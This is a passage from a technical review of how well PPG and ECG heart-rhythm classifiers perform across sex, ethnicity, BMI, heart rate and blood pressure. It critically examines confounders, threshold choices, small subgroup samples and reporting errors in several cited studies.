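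For flutter, the AUROC was 0.84 in women and 0.75 in men. Sensitivity was 74% in women and 60% in men, again with specificity at 80% or more. Only 210 patients in the dataset had flutter, so the test folds probably included about 42 of them. The AUROC gap between Black patients (0.93) and White patients (0.74) is wider, but perhaps only four of the Black patients tested had flutter. Results vary more for the rarest rhythms. For ventricular tachycardia, AUROCs range from 0.39 to 0.84 across ethnic groups.

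### Heart rate as a hidden cause

Heart rate affected AF detection more than any of the other four traits. The AUROC was 0.88 below 60 beats a minute, 0.96 from 60 to 100 and 0.97 above 100. With specificity set as before, sensitivity rose from 79% in the slowest group to 93% in the middle group and 96% in the fastest.

Part of the reason may be that a fast rhythm gives the classifier more intervals to judge. A 30-second segment contains 25 beats at 50 a minute and 60 at 120. *Performance of the imPulse device for the detection of atrial fibrillation*, a hospital test of a different AF detector, found a similar pattern, with a sensitivity of 95.2% at 80 beats a minute or more and 65.0% below that. But only about 20 patients in each heart-rate group had AF, and the two analyses treated uncertain results slightly differently.

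If heart rates differ between groups, the classifier's sensitivity can differ too, even if it treats everyone with the same heart rate alike. Heart rate is then a confounder. Suppose 30% of the AF segments in one group are slow, 50% are normal and 20% are fast, while in a second group the shares are 5%, 45% and 50%. If the three sensitivities above applied to both groups, overall sensitivity would be 89.4% in the first and 93.8% in the second, a 4.4-point gap due entirely to heart rate.

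Heart rate can also raise AUROC because it is a clue to the rhythm. In *Real-world validation of smartphone-based photoplethysmography for rate and rhythm monitoring*, the average heart rate was 94.7 beats a minute in AF and 65.7 in sinus rhythm. Heart rate is a weaker clue in intensive care, where many patients have a fast pulse without AF. The Boston dataset has about twice as many segments of sinus tachycardia as of AF.

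The third task shows how much this clue can help a classifier. For normal-rate sinus rhythm, the AUROC was 0.93 over all segments but only 0.72, 0.86 and 0.76 within the slow, normal and fast classes. Easy pairs raise the overall figure. An example is a sinus segment at 70 beats a minute and a sinus tachycardia segment at 120. Similarly, AF would be easier to detect in a group where people with AF had fast pulses and the others had slow ones, even if the classifier read that group's pulse waves no better.

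The heart-rate results also show errors in the data. Moulaeifard and colleagues report an AUROC for sinus tachycardia among segments with fewer than 60 beats a minute, although sinus tachycardia means a rate above 100. For any of those segments labelled as sinus tachycardia, either the label from the notes or the heart rate from the ECG must be wrong.

Pfohl, Harris and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding challenges to the interpretation of disaggregated evaluations of algorithmic fairness*, recommend weighted comparisons to deal with confounders. Here, analysts would weight the segments so that the groups had the same distribution of heart rates, then compare accuracy again. They should do this separately for segments with and without AF, because AF tends to raise heart rate. Moulaeifard and colleagues do not give heart rates by sex, BMI or ethnicity, so readers cannot tell from their tables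 how much of each gap would remain.

### Blood pressure in a selected sample

Only 2,391 of the 6,189 patients have blood-pressure data, which came from a continuous recording of pressure in an artery. This usually requires a thin tube inside the vessel, which doctors mainly insert when a patient is unstable or has had major surgery. The blood-pressure results therefore describe a selected group of patients, which may be why the AUROC for AF was 0.97 or higher in four of the five classes but 0.96 in the full test set.

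Blood pressure is also an unusual grouping variable because it is assigned to each segment rather than each patient, so someone whose pressure falls overnight can supply segments to several classes. Treatment can also put very different patients in the same class. A systolic pressure of 115 may come from a stable patient or from one in shock who is receiving a drug that narrows the blood vessels, and their finger pulses could look quite different.

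The classes also overlap. A reading of 125/55 counts as elevated because of its systolic pressure and as hypotension because its diastolic pressure is below 60. Moulaeifard and colleagues explain how they chose between two stages of hypertension, but not how they classified readings like this. Stiff arteries often produce a high systolic and a low diastolic pressure, so the hypotension class may include older patients whose systolic pressure was not low.

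The hypotension class had the lowest AUROCs for AF (0.95) and sinus rhythm (0.88). This fits the prediction that very low pressure makes a finger pulse harder to detect. *Good Practice Guide for quantifying uncertainties for machine learning models* (2026) lists poor blood flow from narrowed vessels among the main reasons for low-quality PPG signals. AF sensitivity was 94% in stage 2 hypertension, compared with 99% in the three classes between hypotension and stage 2. Moulaeifard and colleagues conclude that blood pressure has little influence on the detection of common rhythms. That is reasonable for AF, at least in patients ill enough to need continuous monitoring of arterial pressure.

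### Separate thresholds probably hide some gaps

For each group, the tables also give sensitivity at a specificity of at least 80%, and specificity at a sensitivity of at least 80%. Moulaeifard and colleagues do not state whether they set the thresholds for these figures once for everyone or separately for each group, but judging from the results, they very likely set them separately.

If a group has a sensitivity of 90% at a specificity of 80%, raising the threshold until sensitivity falls to 80% will leave specificity at 80% or higher, because a higher threshold cannot lower specificity. So if the analysts set thresholds within each group, a group's sensitivity at 80% specificity and its specificity at 80% sensitivity must both be above 80% or both below it. If they used a shared threshold, a group with generally low scores could have a sensitivity well below 80% and a specificity well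 above it.

The tables contain more than 250 of these pairs, and apart from rounding, all but one follow the rule. For example, the figures are 79% and 78% for AF in slow rhythms, and 66% and 62% for sinus rhythm in Hispanic patients. The exception is flutter in White patients, with 92% and 58%. In the third task, both figures for the same patients are 61%, so the 92% is probably a misprint.

The AF sensitivities of 92% for women and 93% for men are therefore those of a device that knows the user's sex and sets its threshold accordingly. With one threshold for everyone, the gap could be much wider, and the AUROC within each sex would not show it.

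Comparing the pooled AUROC with each group's own AUROC is a weak check for shifted scores. If one group's scores are shifted, pooling usually puts more pairs in the wrong order, and the pooled AUROC falls below the separate ones. In the invented example of groups A and B, where every score in B was 20 points lower, the AUROC is 0.978 in each group and 0.963 when pooled. That is a drop of only 0.015, although the groups' sensitivity differed by 30 percentage points. In the Boston data, the AUROC for AF is 0.96 for everyone, 0.95 for women and 0.96 for men, which shows no sign of a shift, but rounding to two decimal places could hide a smaller shift that is still important.

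A direct test would be easy. The code is public, and other scientists can apply for access to the data. They could choose one threshold on the validation fold, apply it to all test patients and report sensitivity and specificity for each group.

### Better results in obesity

The classifier detected AF best in obese patients, although simulations predicted that a higher BMI would weaken the PPG signal. Its sensitivity was 97% in obese patients, 87% in overweight patients and 89% in patients with a normal BMI.

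The sensor's position may explain why obesity did not make the results worse. The simulations modelled the wrist, but the sensor was on the fingertip, which holds much less fat. The quality filter would also have removed the weakest signals.

None of this explains why the classifier performed better on obese patients than on everyone else. Moulaeifard and colleagues suggest that obesity changes the stiffness of the arteries and so the shape of the pulse, which may give the network more information to use. But AF detection relies mainly on timing, and the classifier did not do similarly well on patients with high blood pressure, which is also associated with stiff arteries.

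Differences between the patients are at least as plausible an explanation. People of normal weight in intensive care may be older or frailer, and may have slower heart rates or more pacemakers. The training data may also have been skewed towards heavier patients. A person of the dataset's average weight (82.2 kg) and height (169.5 cm) has a BMI of 28.6, in the overweight range. The BMI results cover only patients with a recorded height and weight, and exclude underweight patients because there were too few samples.

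### Waveform differences or bias

Moulaeifard and colleagues report "marked performance differences across subgroups" in their abstract, but in the discussion they call the results largely stable across blood-pressure classes, largely comparable between the sexes and broadly consistent across ethnic groups. Both descriptions have some support. Detection of AF varied little, except with BMI and heart rate, while detection of sinus rhythm, flutter and the rare rhythms varied a great deal. Someone who reads only the abstract could wrongly conclude that AF detection differs markedly between men and women or between ethnic groups.

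The abstract also says the variations "appear to reflect population-specific waveform differences rather than systematic bias in model behavior". The researchers did not test this explanation. They did not compare the groups' pulse waves or check whether the gaps disappeared when patients had similar waves.

The framework of Pfohl and colleagues helps to separate the possible explanations. If AF and other rhythms each produced the same kinds of signal in every group, and the groups differed only in how common AF is, a classifier that is not given the patient's group would have the same sensitivity and specificity in every group at any shared threshold, and so the same AUROC. A gap too large to be chance therefore means that either signals with the same label differ between groups or the way patients entered the dataset has distorted the comparison. The paper's explanation is plausible to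 that extent, but "signals" here covers heart rate, the mix of non-AF rhythms and mislabelled segments as well as the shape of the pulse.

Waveform differences do not rule out bias. A network may do badly on a group because that group's pulses look different and the training data included few of them. Those patients would still receive less accurate results, and more training data might help them. Pfohl and colleagues show that even the best possible model can perform unequally when groups differ in health. They also show that biased selection can hide errors, so equal results do not prove fairness.

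Results by group for the small network would have been a useful first check. If both networks had the same gaps, the cause would more likely lie in the data than in one network's design. Training the same network several times from different random starting points would also show how much the gaps vary by chance. Neither check would show whether a network is less accurate for a group because the training data included too few people from that group. Testing that requires changing who is in the training data and measuring the effect, as other researchers have done with recordings from the same archive.

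## Experiments that change who is in the training data

If a classifier is less accurate for a group because its training data included few people from that group, adding more of them should help. To test this, researchers train the same model several times on different mixes of people and run every version on the same test recordings. They also keep the number of training recordings equal, since a larger set usually produces a better model regardless of who is in it.

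Suppose researchers train one version of a model on men only and another on women only. If each does better on its own sex, it has learned sex-specific patterns, and a balanced training set should narrow the gap. If both do equally well on everyone, the mix of sexes does not matter. If one does better on both sexes, its training recordings were probably more informative, perhaps because they came from more patients or had more accurate labels.

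In *Investigation of the Impact of Demographic Imbalance in the Training Data* (2026), Aston, Krishnadas and colleagues at the UK's National Physical Laboratory varied whose PPG recordings were used to train AF detection. They concluded that detection depends strongly on the ethnicity of the patients in the training data. Their figures support this only weakly, mainly because the Hispanic training set contained so few people with AF. A similar experiment with ECGs found that training on one sex or race had little effect. Attempts to close accuracy gaps by rebalancing the training data have had mixed results.

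### The training sets

The laboratory used an earlier release of the Boston intensive-care dataset in Moulaeifard and colleagues' benchmark and kept only high-quality signals showing AF or sinus rhythm. Each rhythm made up half of every training and test set, so guessing would give an accuracy of 50%.

| Trait | Training sets | Recordings in each | Test recordings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sex | 100%, 75%, 50%, 25% or 0% women | 20,000 | 8,000 |
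| Age | 46–60, 61–75, 76–90, or an equal mix | 20,000 | 6,000 |
| Ethnicity | White, Black, Hispanic, Asian, or an equal mix | 4,000 | 4,000 |
| BMI | Healthy, overweight, obese, severely obese (40 or more), or an equal mix | 10,000 | 8,000 |

Aston and colleagues tested the models in two ways. In cross-validation, they trained on all but one fold of a training set, tested on the remaining fold, and repeated this for every fold. They also tested all the resulting models on the same separate test set. Only the separate test set allows a fair comparison of the models. In cross-validation, a model trained only on Hispanic patients is also tested only on Hispanic patients, so a low score could mean either that the model is poor or that those patients are hard to classify.

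They compared three methods:

- A convolutional neural network took in the raw PPG signal.
- A random forest, which combines the votes of many decision trees, used features that the researchers had designed. These included the variation in the intervals between beats, the similarity of one beat to the next and the stability of the dicrotic notch.
- A small neural network with one hidden layer of 125 units used the signal's spectrum, which gives the strength of the signal at each frequency. A regular pulse produces a sharp peak, and AF spreads the signal over more frequencies. The researchers divided each spectrum by its total, which removed differences in overall signal strength.

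### Results by sex and age

The raw-signal network was the most sensitive to the sex mix of its training data. It was most accurate when the training and test patients were of the same sex. On the mixed test set, it did best after training mostly on women, and its accuracy fell as the share of women fell, although results varied widely between folds.

The performance of the feature-based models hardly changed with the sex mix of the training data. The spectrum models changed slightly, and those trained only on men were the most accurate on women, the opposite of what we would expect if under-representation reduced accuracy. Aston and colleagues suggest that the raw-signal network responds to sex differences in the pulse wave, while the engineered features capture irregularity common to both sexes. This is consistent with the earlier argument that a classifier can detect AF from the timing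 of beats without using their shape.

Age had a different pattern. Feature-based models trained on the youngest group and those trained on an equal mix of ages both scored about 50% on the mixed-age test set, no better than guessing. The peak finder may have contributed. It accepted even very small peaks as heartbeats if they were at least 0.3 seconds apart, so it could have counted the second peak of a pulse wave as an extra beat. That peak is usually clearer in younger people, whose arteries are less stiff.

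### Results by ethnicity and BMI

When trained and tested on one ethnic group at a time in cross-validation, the raw-signal network was about 82.5% accurate for White patients, 72.5% for Black patients, 65% for Asian patients and 55% for Hispanic patients. The report gives the same figures for the feature-based models trained on Black, Asian and Hispanic patients. Two such different methods are unlikely to agree this closely, so one set of figures may be a copying error.

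The raw-signal network's accuracy changed much less on the separate test set. It was mostly between 72% and 80% in each ethnic group, whichever group the network had trained on. Yet the report's conclusion describes "strong ethnicity dependence" for this method.

The other two methods did depend on the training group, but training on a group often didn't improve accuracy for that group. Among the feature-based models, those trained on White patients were the most accurate on Black patients, and those trained on Black patients were the least accurate. For both Hispanic and Asian patients, the spectrum models trained on White patients did best and those trained on Hispanic patients did worst. Only White patients got the best results from models trained on their own group.

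Aston and colleagues also measured the calibration of the feature-based models with the expected calibration error (ECE). They sorted predictions into bins by confidence and compared each bin's average confidence with its accuracy:

ECE = Σ (n_b / N) × |accuracy_b − confidence_b|

Here n_b is the number of predictions in bin b and N is the total. A model that was always 90% confident but right only 56% of the time would have an error of 0.34.

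| Ethnicity training set | Calibration error | BMI training set | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|
| White | 0.040 | Obese | 0.085 |
| Equal mix | 0.055 | Overweight | 0.096 |
| Black | 0.176 | Equal mix | 0.100 |
| Asian | 0.186 | Healthy | 0.117 |
| Hispanic | 0.342 | Severely obese | 0.283 |

Across the five training sets with different proportions of men and women, the error was only 0.024 to 0.034. These sets were five times as large as the ones used to vary ethnicity, so the comparison does not show that ethnicity matters more than sex.

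The BMI results on the separate test set give little sign that the training mix matters. The raw-signal network was about 80% accurate whichever BMI group it was trained on. The spectrum models' accuracy varied with the patients they were tested on, at about 87% for healthy and obese patients, 82% for overweight patients and 70% for severely obese patients. The feature-based models scored about 50% on most of the BMI test groups, even after balanced training. That is no better than guessing, so their results cannot show whether a different mix of patients would help, although Aston and colleagues call these models "highly sensitive" to BMI.

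### Too few Hispanic patients with AF

The dataset had 186,907 high-quality AF recordings from White patients but only 2,608 from Hispanic patients. The experiment needed 2,500 of the Hispanic recordings, 500 for each of five folds, with no patient in more than one fold. To fill the folds, Aston and colleagues had to take all 500 Hispanic AF recordings in each of two folds from a single patient, so two patients supplied 40% of the Hispanic AF recordings used.

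Four folds formed the training set and the fifth was the test set. Each round of cross-validation trained on three of those four folds, so two people could have supplied two-thirds of the AF examples. The White-only set had the same number of recordings, but they probably came from hundreds of people. A model trained on AF recordings from a few patients may learn the shape of those patients' pulses instead of AF itself, and then fail on other Hispanic patients too.

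The results are unstable, as would be expected with so few patients. The spectrum models trained on Hispanic patients averaged about 60% accuracy on Asian patients, with a standard deviation of about 40 percentage points. Because accuracy cannot exceed 100%, a spread that wide means at least one model had an accuracy of about 30% or less.

Some of the BMI sets may also have relied on a few people. When one fold was short of AF recordings, the researchers filled it by moving in all but one of the patients from another part of the dataset.

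The number of patients explains more of the results than melanin, which Aston and colleagues offer as a possible reason why models trained on White patients do worse on other groups. If melanin were the main cause, training on Black patients should have produced the best models for Black patients, but it did not. A better experiment would draw the White AF recordings from as few people as the Hispanic ones, then repeat the test with different random selections. If the White-only models became just as unreliable, ethnicity would not be the cause.

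### Errors in the methods and the calibration plots

The report gives the filter band for the feature-based method as 0.5–0.8 Hz, or 30 to 48 cycles a minute. Most resting hearts beat 60 to 100 times a minute, so this filter would remove much of the pulse. The narrow band is probably a misprint, since the benchmark used 0.5–8 Hz and the feature-based models reached about 82% on White patients. If the software did use it, that would help explain the scores near 50%.

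Another feature measures the signal's power between 0.7 and 3 Hz, excluding a band of ±25 Hz around the heart-rate peak. That band covers the whole range, so the feature would always be zero. The intended value was probably ±0.25 Hz. The researchers also describe 60-second windows, although each recording lasts 30 seconds. This is probably harmless, because their rule for leftover signal would turn each recording into one short window.

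A more important problem is that Aston and colleagues seem to misread the calibration plots for age and BMI, where they call curves above the diagonal overconfident. These plots usually show predicted probability on the horizontal axis and observed frequency on the vertical axis, with a diagonal line for perfect calibration. Unless they swapped the axes, a curve above the diagonal means that events happen more often than the model predicts, so the model is underconfident.

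The calibration errors in the table are still valid, since they don't measure direction. But direction matters to patients because it determines whether a fixed threshold leads to more missed cases or more false alarms.

### Why two analyses of one dataset disagree

Moulaeifard and colleagues found broadly consistent AF detection across ethnic groups in the same hospital's data, with AUROCs of 0.95 to 0.98. Philip Aston co-wrote both studies, and both date from March 2026, but neither discusses the other's results. Their designs differ in almost every respect.

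| | Benchmark | National Physical Laboratory |
|---|---|---|
| What changes | The group tested | The group trained on and the group tested |
| Training recordings | Over 4 million | 4,000 for each ethnicity set |
| People with AF in training | About 800 | Very few in the Hispanic-only set |
| Task | AF against all other rhythms | AF against sinus rhythm |
| Share of recordings with AF | About 9% | 50% |
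| Main measure | AUROC | Accuracy |

The benchmark's network trained on more than a thousand times as many recordings. Most came from White patients, but the data included people from every group and hundreds of people with AF. The laboratory's single-group models each learned AF from one group, and the Hispanic model learned it from only a handful of patients. Both results can be correct, because a network trained on thousands of patients may work well for a minority group even though a few people from that group are not enough to train one.

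The laboratory's equal-mix models are the closest match to the benchmark, since they were also trained on all four groups. In cross-validation, the raw-signal version was about 10 percentage points more accurate in White patients than in Hispanic patients. Part of this gap could arise because accuracy, unlike AUROC, depends on the decision threshold. In the invented example of groups A and B, which had equal AUROCs, a shared threshold would give 93% accuracy in group A and 80% in group B if half of each group had AF.

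The benchmark also had a weak result for Hispanic patients, an AUROC of 0.82 for sinus rhythm. Both studies drew on the same patients, so a few unusual patients could have lowered both results. For a developer with a large and varied dataset, the benchmark is the better guide to how a classifier will perform. The laboratory's experiment is more relevant to a small dataset, where the number of patients matters more than the number of recordings.

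### ECG models trained on one sex or race

*Artificial intelligence electrocardiography for left ventricular systolic dysfunction demonstrates preserved performance* (Hsieh, Agrawal and colleagues, 2026) reports a larger experiment with an ECG foundation model, a network first trained on a large collection of recordings without diagnoses. The researchers divided each of 983,200 ECGs into 600 small patches, hid three-quarters of them and trained the network to reconstruct the missing parts. They then fine-tuned it to detect low ejection fraction, using data from patients in three American health systems who had both an ECG and a heart ultrasound.

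The experiments compared versions of the model fine-tuned on men, women or both, and on White patients, non-White patients or both, with the same number of ECGs each time. The table gives their AUROCs on the same 8,963 test patients.

| Training patients | Women | Men |
|---|---|---|
| Men only | 0.882 | 0.891 |
| Women only | 0.864 | 0.858 |
| Both | 0.875 | 0.880 |

| Training patients | White | Black | Asian | Other |
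|---|---|---|---|---|
| White only | 0.907 | 0.925 | 0.907 | 0.912 |
| Non-White only | 0.907 | 0.908 | 0.900 | 0.911 |
| Both | 0.910 | 0.916 | 0.925 | 0.911 |

A model trained only on men did better on women than a model trained only on women, even though sex affects the size and shape of the ECG's waves. Low ejection fraction may have been more common in the men, which would have given the men-only model more cases to learn from. For Black patients, training only on White patients gave the highest AUROC of the three versions. For Asian patients, the mixed set gave an AUROC about 0.02 higher than either of the others.

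These differences are small, and some could be due to chance. The study gives a 95% confidence interval of 0.902 to 0.911 for the White-trained model on Asian patients. But only about 93 of the 925 Asian patients had the condition, judging by the model's sensitivity, specificity and predictive value, and a standard formula for that many cases gives an interval of roughly 0.87 to 0.95. The published intervals may reflect variation between training runs more than the limited number of patients. Comparisons of two models on the same patients are more precise than this, but the study gives no intervals for those differences.

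The model also performed fairly well on 54,636 ECGs from another hospital, with AUROCs from 0.82 to 0.92 across the combinations of training set and test group. But the experiment restricted only the fine-tuning data. Pretraining had already included ECGs from both sexes and several populations, so the results do not show how a network trained from the start on only one group would perform.

Hsieh and colleagues, four of whom work at the California company Carelog, suggest that regulators might reconsider guidelines that emphasise strict demographic balance. They also warn that equal AUROCs do not guarantee equal calibration or error rates, and that others should not extend the findings to AF without testing. Their results are good evidence that, for one condition and after broad pretraining, leaving groups out of the fine-tuning data need not cause large gaps between groups.

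### Rebalancing the training data

The simplest remedy is to give each group equal weight in training. *Sex-Based Performance Disparities in Machine Learning Algorithms for Cardiac Disease Prediction* (2024) tried this on two small sets of patient records. Balancing the sexes lowered overall accuracy from 84% to 76% in a heart-failure dataset. In a coronary-artery dataset, it raised accuracy from 86% to 88%, and the models missed 5% of affected women instead of 25%.

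In *FairTune*, Panchumarthi, Kataria and colleagues (2025) tested three remedies on a pretrained network that estimates heart rate from PPG. They fine-tuned the network on one type of recording (wrist, phone or hospital monitor) and tested it on each of the other two.

- Inverse-frequency weighting gives each recording a weight of 1/(2f), where f is its group's share of the data. Women supplied 54.3% of the wrist recordings, so their weight was 0.92 and men's was 1.09.
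- Group distributionally robust optimisation, or GroupDRO, gives more weight to whichever sex has the larger error during training.
- Adversarial debiasing trains a second network to identify sex from the first network's internal values, and trains the first network to make that harder.

The detailed results do not support the abstract's claim that the first two "significantly reduce fairness gaps without compromising accuracy". Across three remedies and six transfers between datasets, the gap in error between men and women widened in 11 of 18 comparisons. In the transfer from wrist to phone, all three remedies reduced both the gap and the overall error. But from hospital to phone, GroupDRO reduced the gap from 4.9 to 2.0 beats a minute while the average error nearly doubled, from 18.7 to 37.0.

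The gap between groups can also narrow because results get worse for the group that was ahead. When the researchers trained and tested on phone recordings, GroupDRO cut the gap between men's and women's average errors from 3.2 to 0.2 beats a minute, but mostly because women's error rose from 8.4 to 10.8, while men's fell from 11.5 to 11.0. With hospital recordings, GroupDRO halved the gap but increased the errors for both sexes. Inverse-frequency weighting made little difference in either case, which is unsurprising for the phone data because the numbers of men and women were already almost equal.

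### Pretraining on broader data

Pretraining may reduce accuracy gaps without changing the labelled data. *Are ECG Foundation Models Always Better?* (Patel, An and Chen, 2026) tested this on 187,694 high-risk patients, using ECGs to predict who would develop heart failure. It measured performance with the C-index, which is similar to AUROC but accounts for when each patient develops the condition.

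| Model | Overall C-index | Gap between racial groups |
|---|---|---|
| Pretrained foundation model | 0.791 | 0.028 |
| Same network without pretraining | 0.789 | 0.055 |
| Smaller network without pretraining | 0.800 | 0.050 |

Pretraining was associated with half the accuracy gap between ethnic groups, but the smaller network was more accurate in White, Black and Asian patients, so choosing the model with the smallest gap would make predictions less accurate for all three groups. All three models were most accurate in Black patients, so the gap did not disadvantage them.

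Patel and colleagues did not test whether the differences between the gaps could be due to chance. The figures for Asian patients are uncertain because only about 400 of them developed heart failure. The researchers also kept the pretrained network fixed and trained only a small final part, but trained the other two networks in full. The smaller gap could come from that difference as well as from pretraining.

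*Demographic-Aware Self-Supervised Anomaly Detection Pretraining for Equitable Rare Cardiac Diagnosis* (Huang, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) pretrains a network to restore hidden parts of an ECG and to predict the patient's age, sex and ECG measurements. The researchers present this as a way to make the network's internal features less dependent on demographics. But training a network to predict sex tends to make it keep information about sex, which adversarial debiasing is designed to remove. Keeping that information could still help, as in the earlier example of the QT interval.

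On a test set of 189,440 ECGs, the final model's AUROC was 0.8 percentage points higher in men than in women, its sensitivity 1.2 points higher and its specificity 1.7 points higher. The model was less accurate in children under ten, with an AUROC of 88%. Huang and colleagues do not report these comparisons for a model without demographic pretraining, so the effect of the pretraining on these gaps is unknown. The 73% reduction in their abstract refers to the gap between common and rare diagnoses, which fell from 8.2 to 2.2 points.

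### Adding patients and recalibrating

Collecting more data from a disadvantaged group, seemingly the most direct remedy, often means adding patients from another hospital, with different equipment, illnesses and records. In *Investigating Data Interventions for Subgroup Fairness*, Tan, Shen and Chen (2026) studied this using intensive-care records from 12 American hospitals, not ECG or PPG signals. They trained models on 1,000 samples from one hospital, then added up to 1,000 from another.

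Neither raising an ethnic group's share of the training data nor adding more of its patients reliably improved accuracy for that group. Choosing patients who resembled those at the target hospital did not reliably help either. At one hospital, data from any of the other hospitals improved accuracy for White and Black patients but reduced it for those classed as "Other".

Tan and colleagues found that accuracy was lower when a model's average prediction for a group was far from the group's true rate of the outcome. They got the best results by combining new data with recalibration, which converts a trained model's scores into more accurate probabilities. They recalibrated with isotonic regression, which never reverses the order of two scores. If developers fitted it separately to each group, it could correct the kind of shift in the invented example of groups A and B.

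Recalibration cannot recover information lost in a weak or noisy signal. It also needs enough cases in each group to estimate the conversion, so a conversion fitted to the laboratory's Hispanic AF recordings could be as unreliable as the models trained on them.

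## Hospital ECG models tested by sex, race and body mass index

Hospitals store ECGs alongside the diagnoses that followed, so researchers can test a finished model by comparing its output on old recordings with those diagnoses. In most of these retrospective tests, accuracy differs little between the sexes or between racial groups. The clearest exceptions are an AF detector that missed more cases in men, a digital stethoscope that raised more false alarms in men, and a heart-failure model that worked poorly in young Black patients. Results by BMI are scarce, although hospitals routinely record height and weight.

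### AF detection and missed flutter

*Generalizable and robust deep learning algorithm for atrial fibrillation diagnosis across geography* (Biton, Aldhafeeri and colleagues, 2023) tested ArNet2, a neural network that looks for atrial fibrillation (AF) using only the times between heartbeats, called RR intervals. The recordings came from Holter monitors, portable ECG machines that patients wear for a day or longer. ArNet2 classifies each stretch of 59 RR intervals as mostly AF or not, using the six stretches before it as context. The researchers trained it on 2,147 patients from Virginia and tested it on 402 patients from four countries.

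| Test patients | Sensitivity | Specificity | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Women | 92% | 98% | 0.99 |
| Men | 86% | 97% | 0.98 |
| Aged 60 or under | 93% | 99% | 0.99 |
| Aged 61–75 | 86% | 97% | 0.98 |
| Aged over 75 | 91% | 94% | 0.98 |
| United States | 93% | 96% | 0.99 |
| Japan | 89% | 98% | 0.99 |
| Israel | 83% | 98% | 0.99 |
| China | 95% | 97% | 0.99 |

ArNet2 missed 14% of positive stretches in men and 8% in women, although sex should matter little to the accuracy of a network that uses only the timing of heartbeats. Flutter explains most of the difference, because 83% of it came from men and ArNet2 missed 70% of the flutter stretches. These missed stretches made up 48% of all its misses. The researchers gave AF and flutter the same label, but flutter often produces an even beat, which looks normal in a list of intervals.

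The paper does not report sensitivity for AF alone, but its figures allow a rough estimate. If men and women each contributed about half of the positive stretches, missed flutter lowered sensitivity by about 9 percentage points in men and 2 in women. The remaining misses were about 5% in men and 6% in women, so the gap disappears for AF alone.

Only 19 of the test patients are known to have had flutter, so a few men could have determined the size of the gap. Results would probably be worse in men in other tests too. Biton and colleagues cite a study of 58,820 people in Wisconsin in which flutter was 2.5 times as common in men as in women. ArNet2's predecessor also did worse in men. In *Remote atrial fibrillation burden estimation using deep recurrent neural network* (2020), its average error in estimating the share of time a patient spent in AF was 2.5 percentage points in men and 0.9 in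 women.

The differences between countries are weak evidence about the effect of ethnicity. Flutter was much more common in the Israeli test set than in the American or Chinese ones, which could explain the low sensitivity there. The hospitals also used different recorders. Biton and colleagues acknowledge that they did not examine racial diversity.

ArNet2 also analyzed 1,825 consecutive recordings from a clinic in Haifa and flagged patients whose estimated time in AF passed 4%. Sensitivity was 92% in women and 89% in men, and specificity was 97% and 96%. However, 82% of flags were correct in women and only 67% in men. Much of that gap arose because AF was more common in the women's recordings. The published figures imply that about 13% of women's recordings and 8% of men's contained AF, so false alarms made up a larger share of the men's flags.

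### Predicting AF from a normal rhythm

Some models estimate the risk of AF from an ECG that shows a normal rhythm. These ECGs have no irregular timing to detect, so the models must use subtler features, such as the shape of the beats. Differences between groups could therefore matter more than in AF detection.

*Subgroup-Specific Validation of ECG-based Neural Networks for Predicting Atrial Fibrillation* (Holderied, Knorr and colleagues) tested one such model on 4,943 people without diagnosed atrial fibrillation in the Study of Health in Pomerania (SHIP), a population study in north-eastern Germany. Over the next five to seven years, 67 of them developed the condition. The model's AUROC was 0.75 in people with hypertension and 0.94 in people without it.

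The model may work just as well on ECGs from people with hypertension. These people tend to be older and at higher risk of AF, and people with similar risks are harder to rank. The group without hypertension probably ranges from healthy young adults to a few older people with other heart problems, so their risks are easier to tell apart.

Chance could also play a large part, since the two groups have only 67 cases between them and the conference abstract gives no confidence intervals. Its results for NT-proBNP, a substance in the blood that rises when the heart is under strain, show how unstable the figures are. The model was more accurate in people with at least 125 picograms per millilitre than in those below it (0.78 against 0.69), but when the dividing line was 300, it was less accurate in the higher group (0.68 against 0.76). Holderied and colleagues also tested the model by BMI, but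 the text of the abstract doesn't give the result.

*Single-lead electrocardiogram Artificial Intelligence model with risk factors detects atrial fibrillation* compared 13,479 normal-rhythm ECGs from patients with AF to 53,916 from people without AF, matched for age and sex. Because of the matching, a model could not score well just by recognising older patients. The AUROC was only 0.74, but it was stable in both sexes and from age 40 to 90.

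### Low ejection fraction by race

An early test by race used a model from the Mayo Clinic, a large American hospital group. Noseworthy, Attia and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing and Mitigating Bias in Medical Artificial Intelligence*, asked whether a network could detect an ejection fraction of 35% or less equally well in every racial group, although 96.2% of its training patients were non-Hispanic White. (The ejection fraction is the share of blood that the left ventricle pumps out with each beat.)

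| Test patients | Number | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| White | 44,524 | 0.931 |
| Black | 651 | 0.937 |
| Asian | 557 | 0.961 |
| Hispanic | 331 | 0.937 |
| American Indian or Alaska Native | 223 | 0.938 |

When the researchers trained a network only on the White patients, the AUROC was still at least 0.930 in every group. A separate network, trained to identify race from the ECG, had an AUROC of 0.84 for Black patients and 0.76 for White patients. ECGs therefore contain some information about race, but it did not seem to interfere with detecting a weak heart. Hsieh and colleagues later reached a similar conclusion when they fine-tuned a newer model on one group at a time.

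The smaller groups contained few patients with a low ejection fraction. About 7.8% of patients in the model's original study had the condition. At that rate, the test would have included about 26 Hispanic and 17 American Indian or Alaska Native patients with it.

In *Real-world performance, long-term efficacy, and absence of bias*, Harmon, Carter and colleagues tested the same model, without retraining it, on ECGs from 2019, the year after its development. They raised the cut-off for a low ejection fraction to 40%, in line with clinical guidelines. Among 44,986 patients, the AUROC was 0.903 overall and 0.90–0.93 across racial and ethnic groups, with little difference between the sexes. The monthly AUROC stayed above 0.89.

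The AUROC varied more by care setting than by race. It was 0.925 in outpatients, 0.897 in the emergency department and 0.866 in inpatients. In patients with left bundle branch block, an electrical conduction fault in the heart that widens the QRS complex, it was 0.79. A racial group with more inpatients or conduction faults could therefore have a lower AUROC even if race had no direct effect on the model.

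The results do not fully support the "absence of bias" in the title. The study included 206 Black patients with a low ejection fraction, enough for a useful estimate, but the researchers describe the number of minority patients as small. Several of the researchers could also profit from the model, which Mayo has licensed to two companies.

### A later version at four other hospitals

A test outside Mayo is stronger evidence because the patients, staff and equipment all differ. Carter, Johnson and colleagues (2026), in *Multisite, External Validation of an AI-Enabled ECG Algorithm*, tested a commercial version of the model on 13,960 patients from Boston, New York, South Dakota and Utah. Sensitivity was 84.5% and specificity was 83.6%. Performance did not differ significantly by sex or race. The sample included 716 American Indian or Alaska Native patients, a group that most studies barely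 include.

They compared the groups using the diagnostic odds ratio, which combines sensitivity and specificity:

odds ratio = [sensitivity ÷ (1 − sensitivity)] × [specificity ÷ (1 − specificity)]

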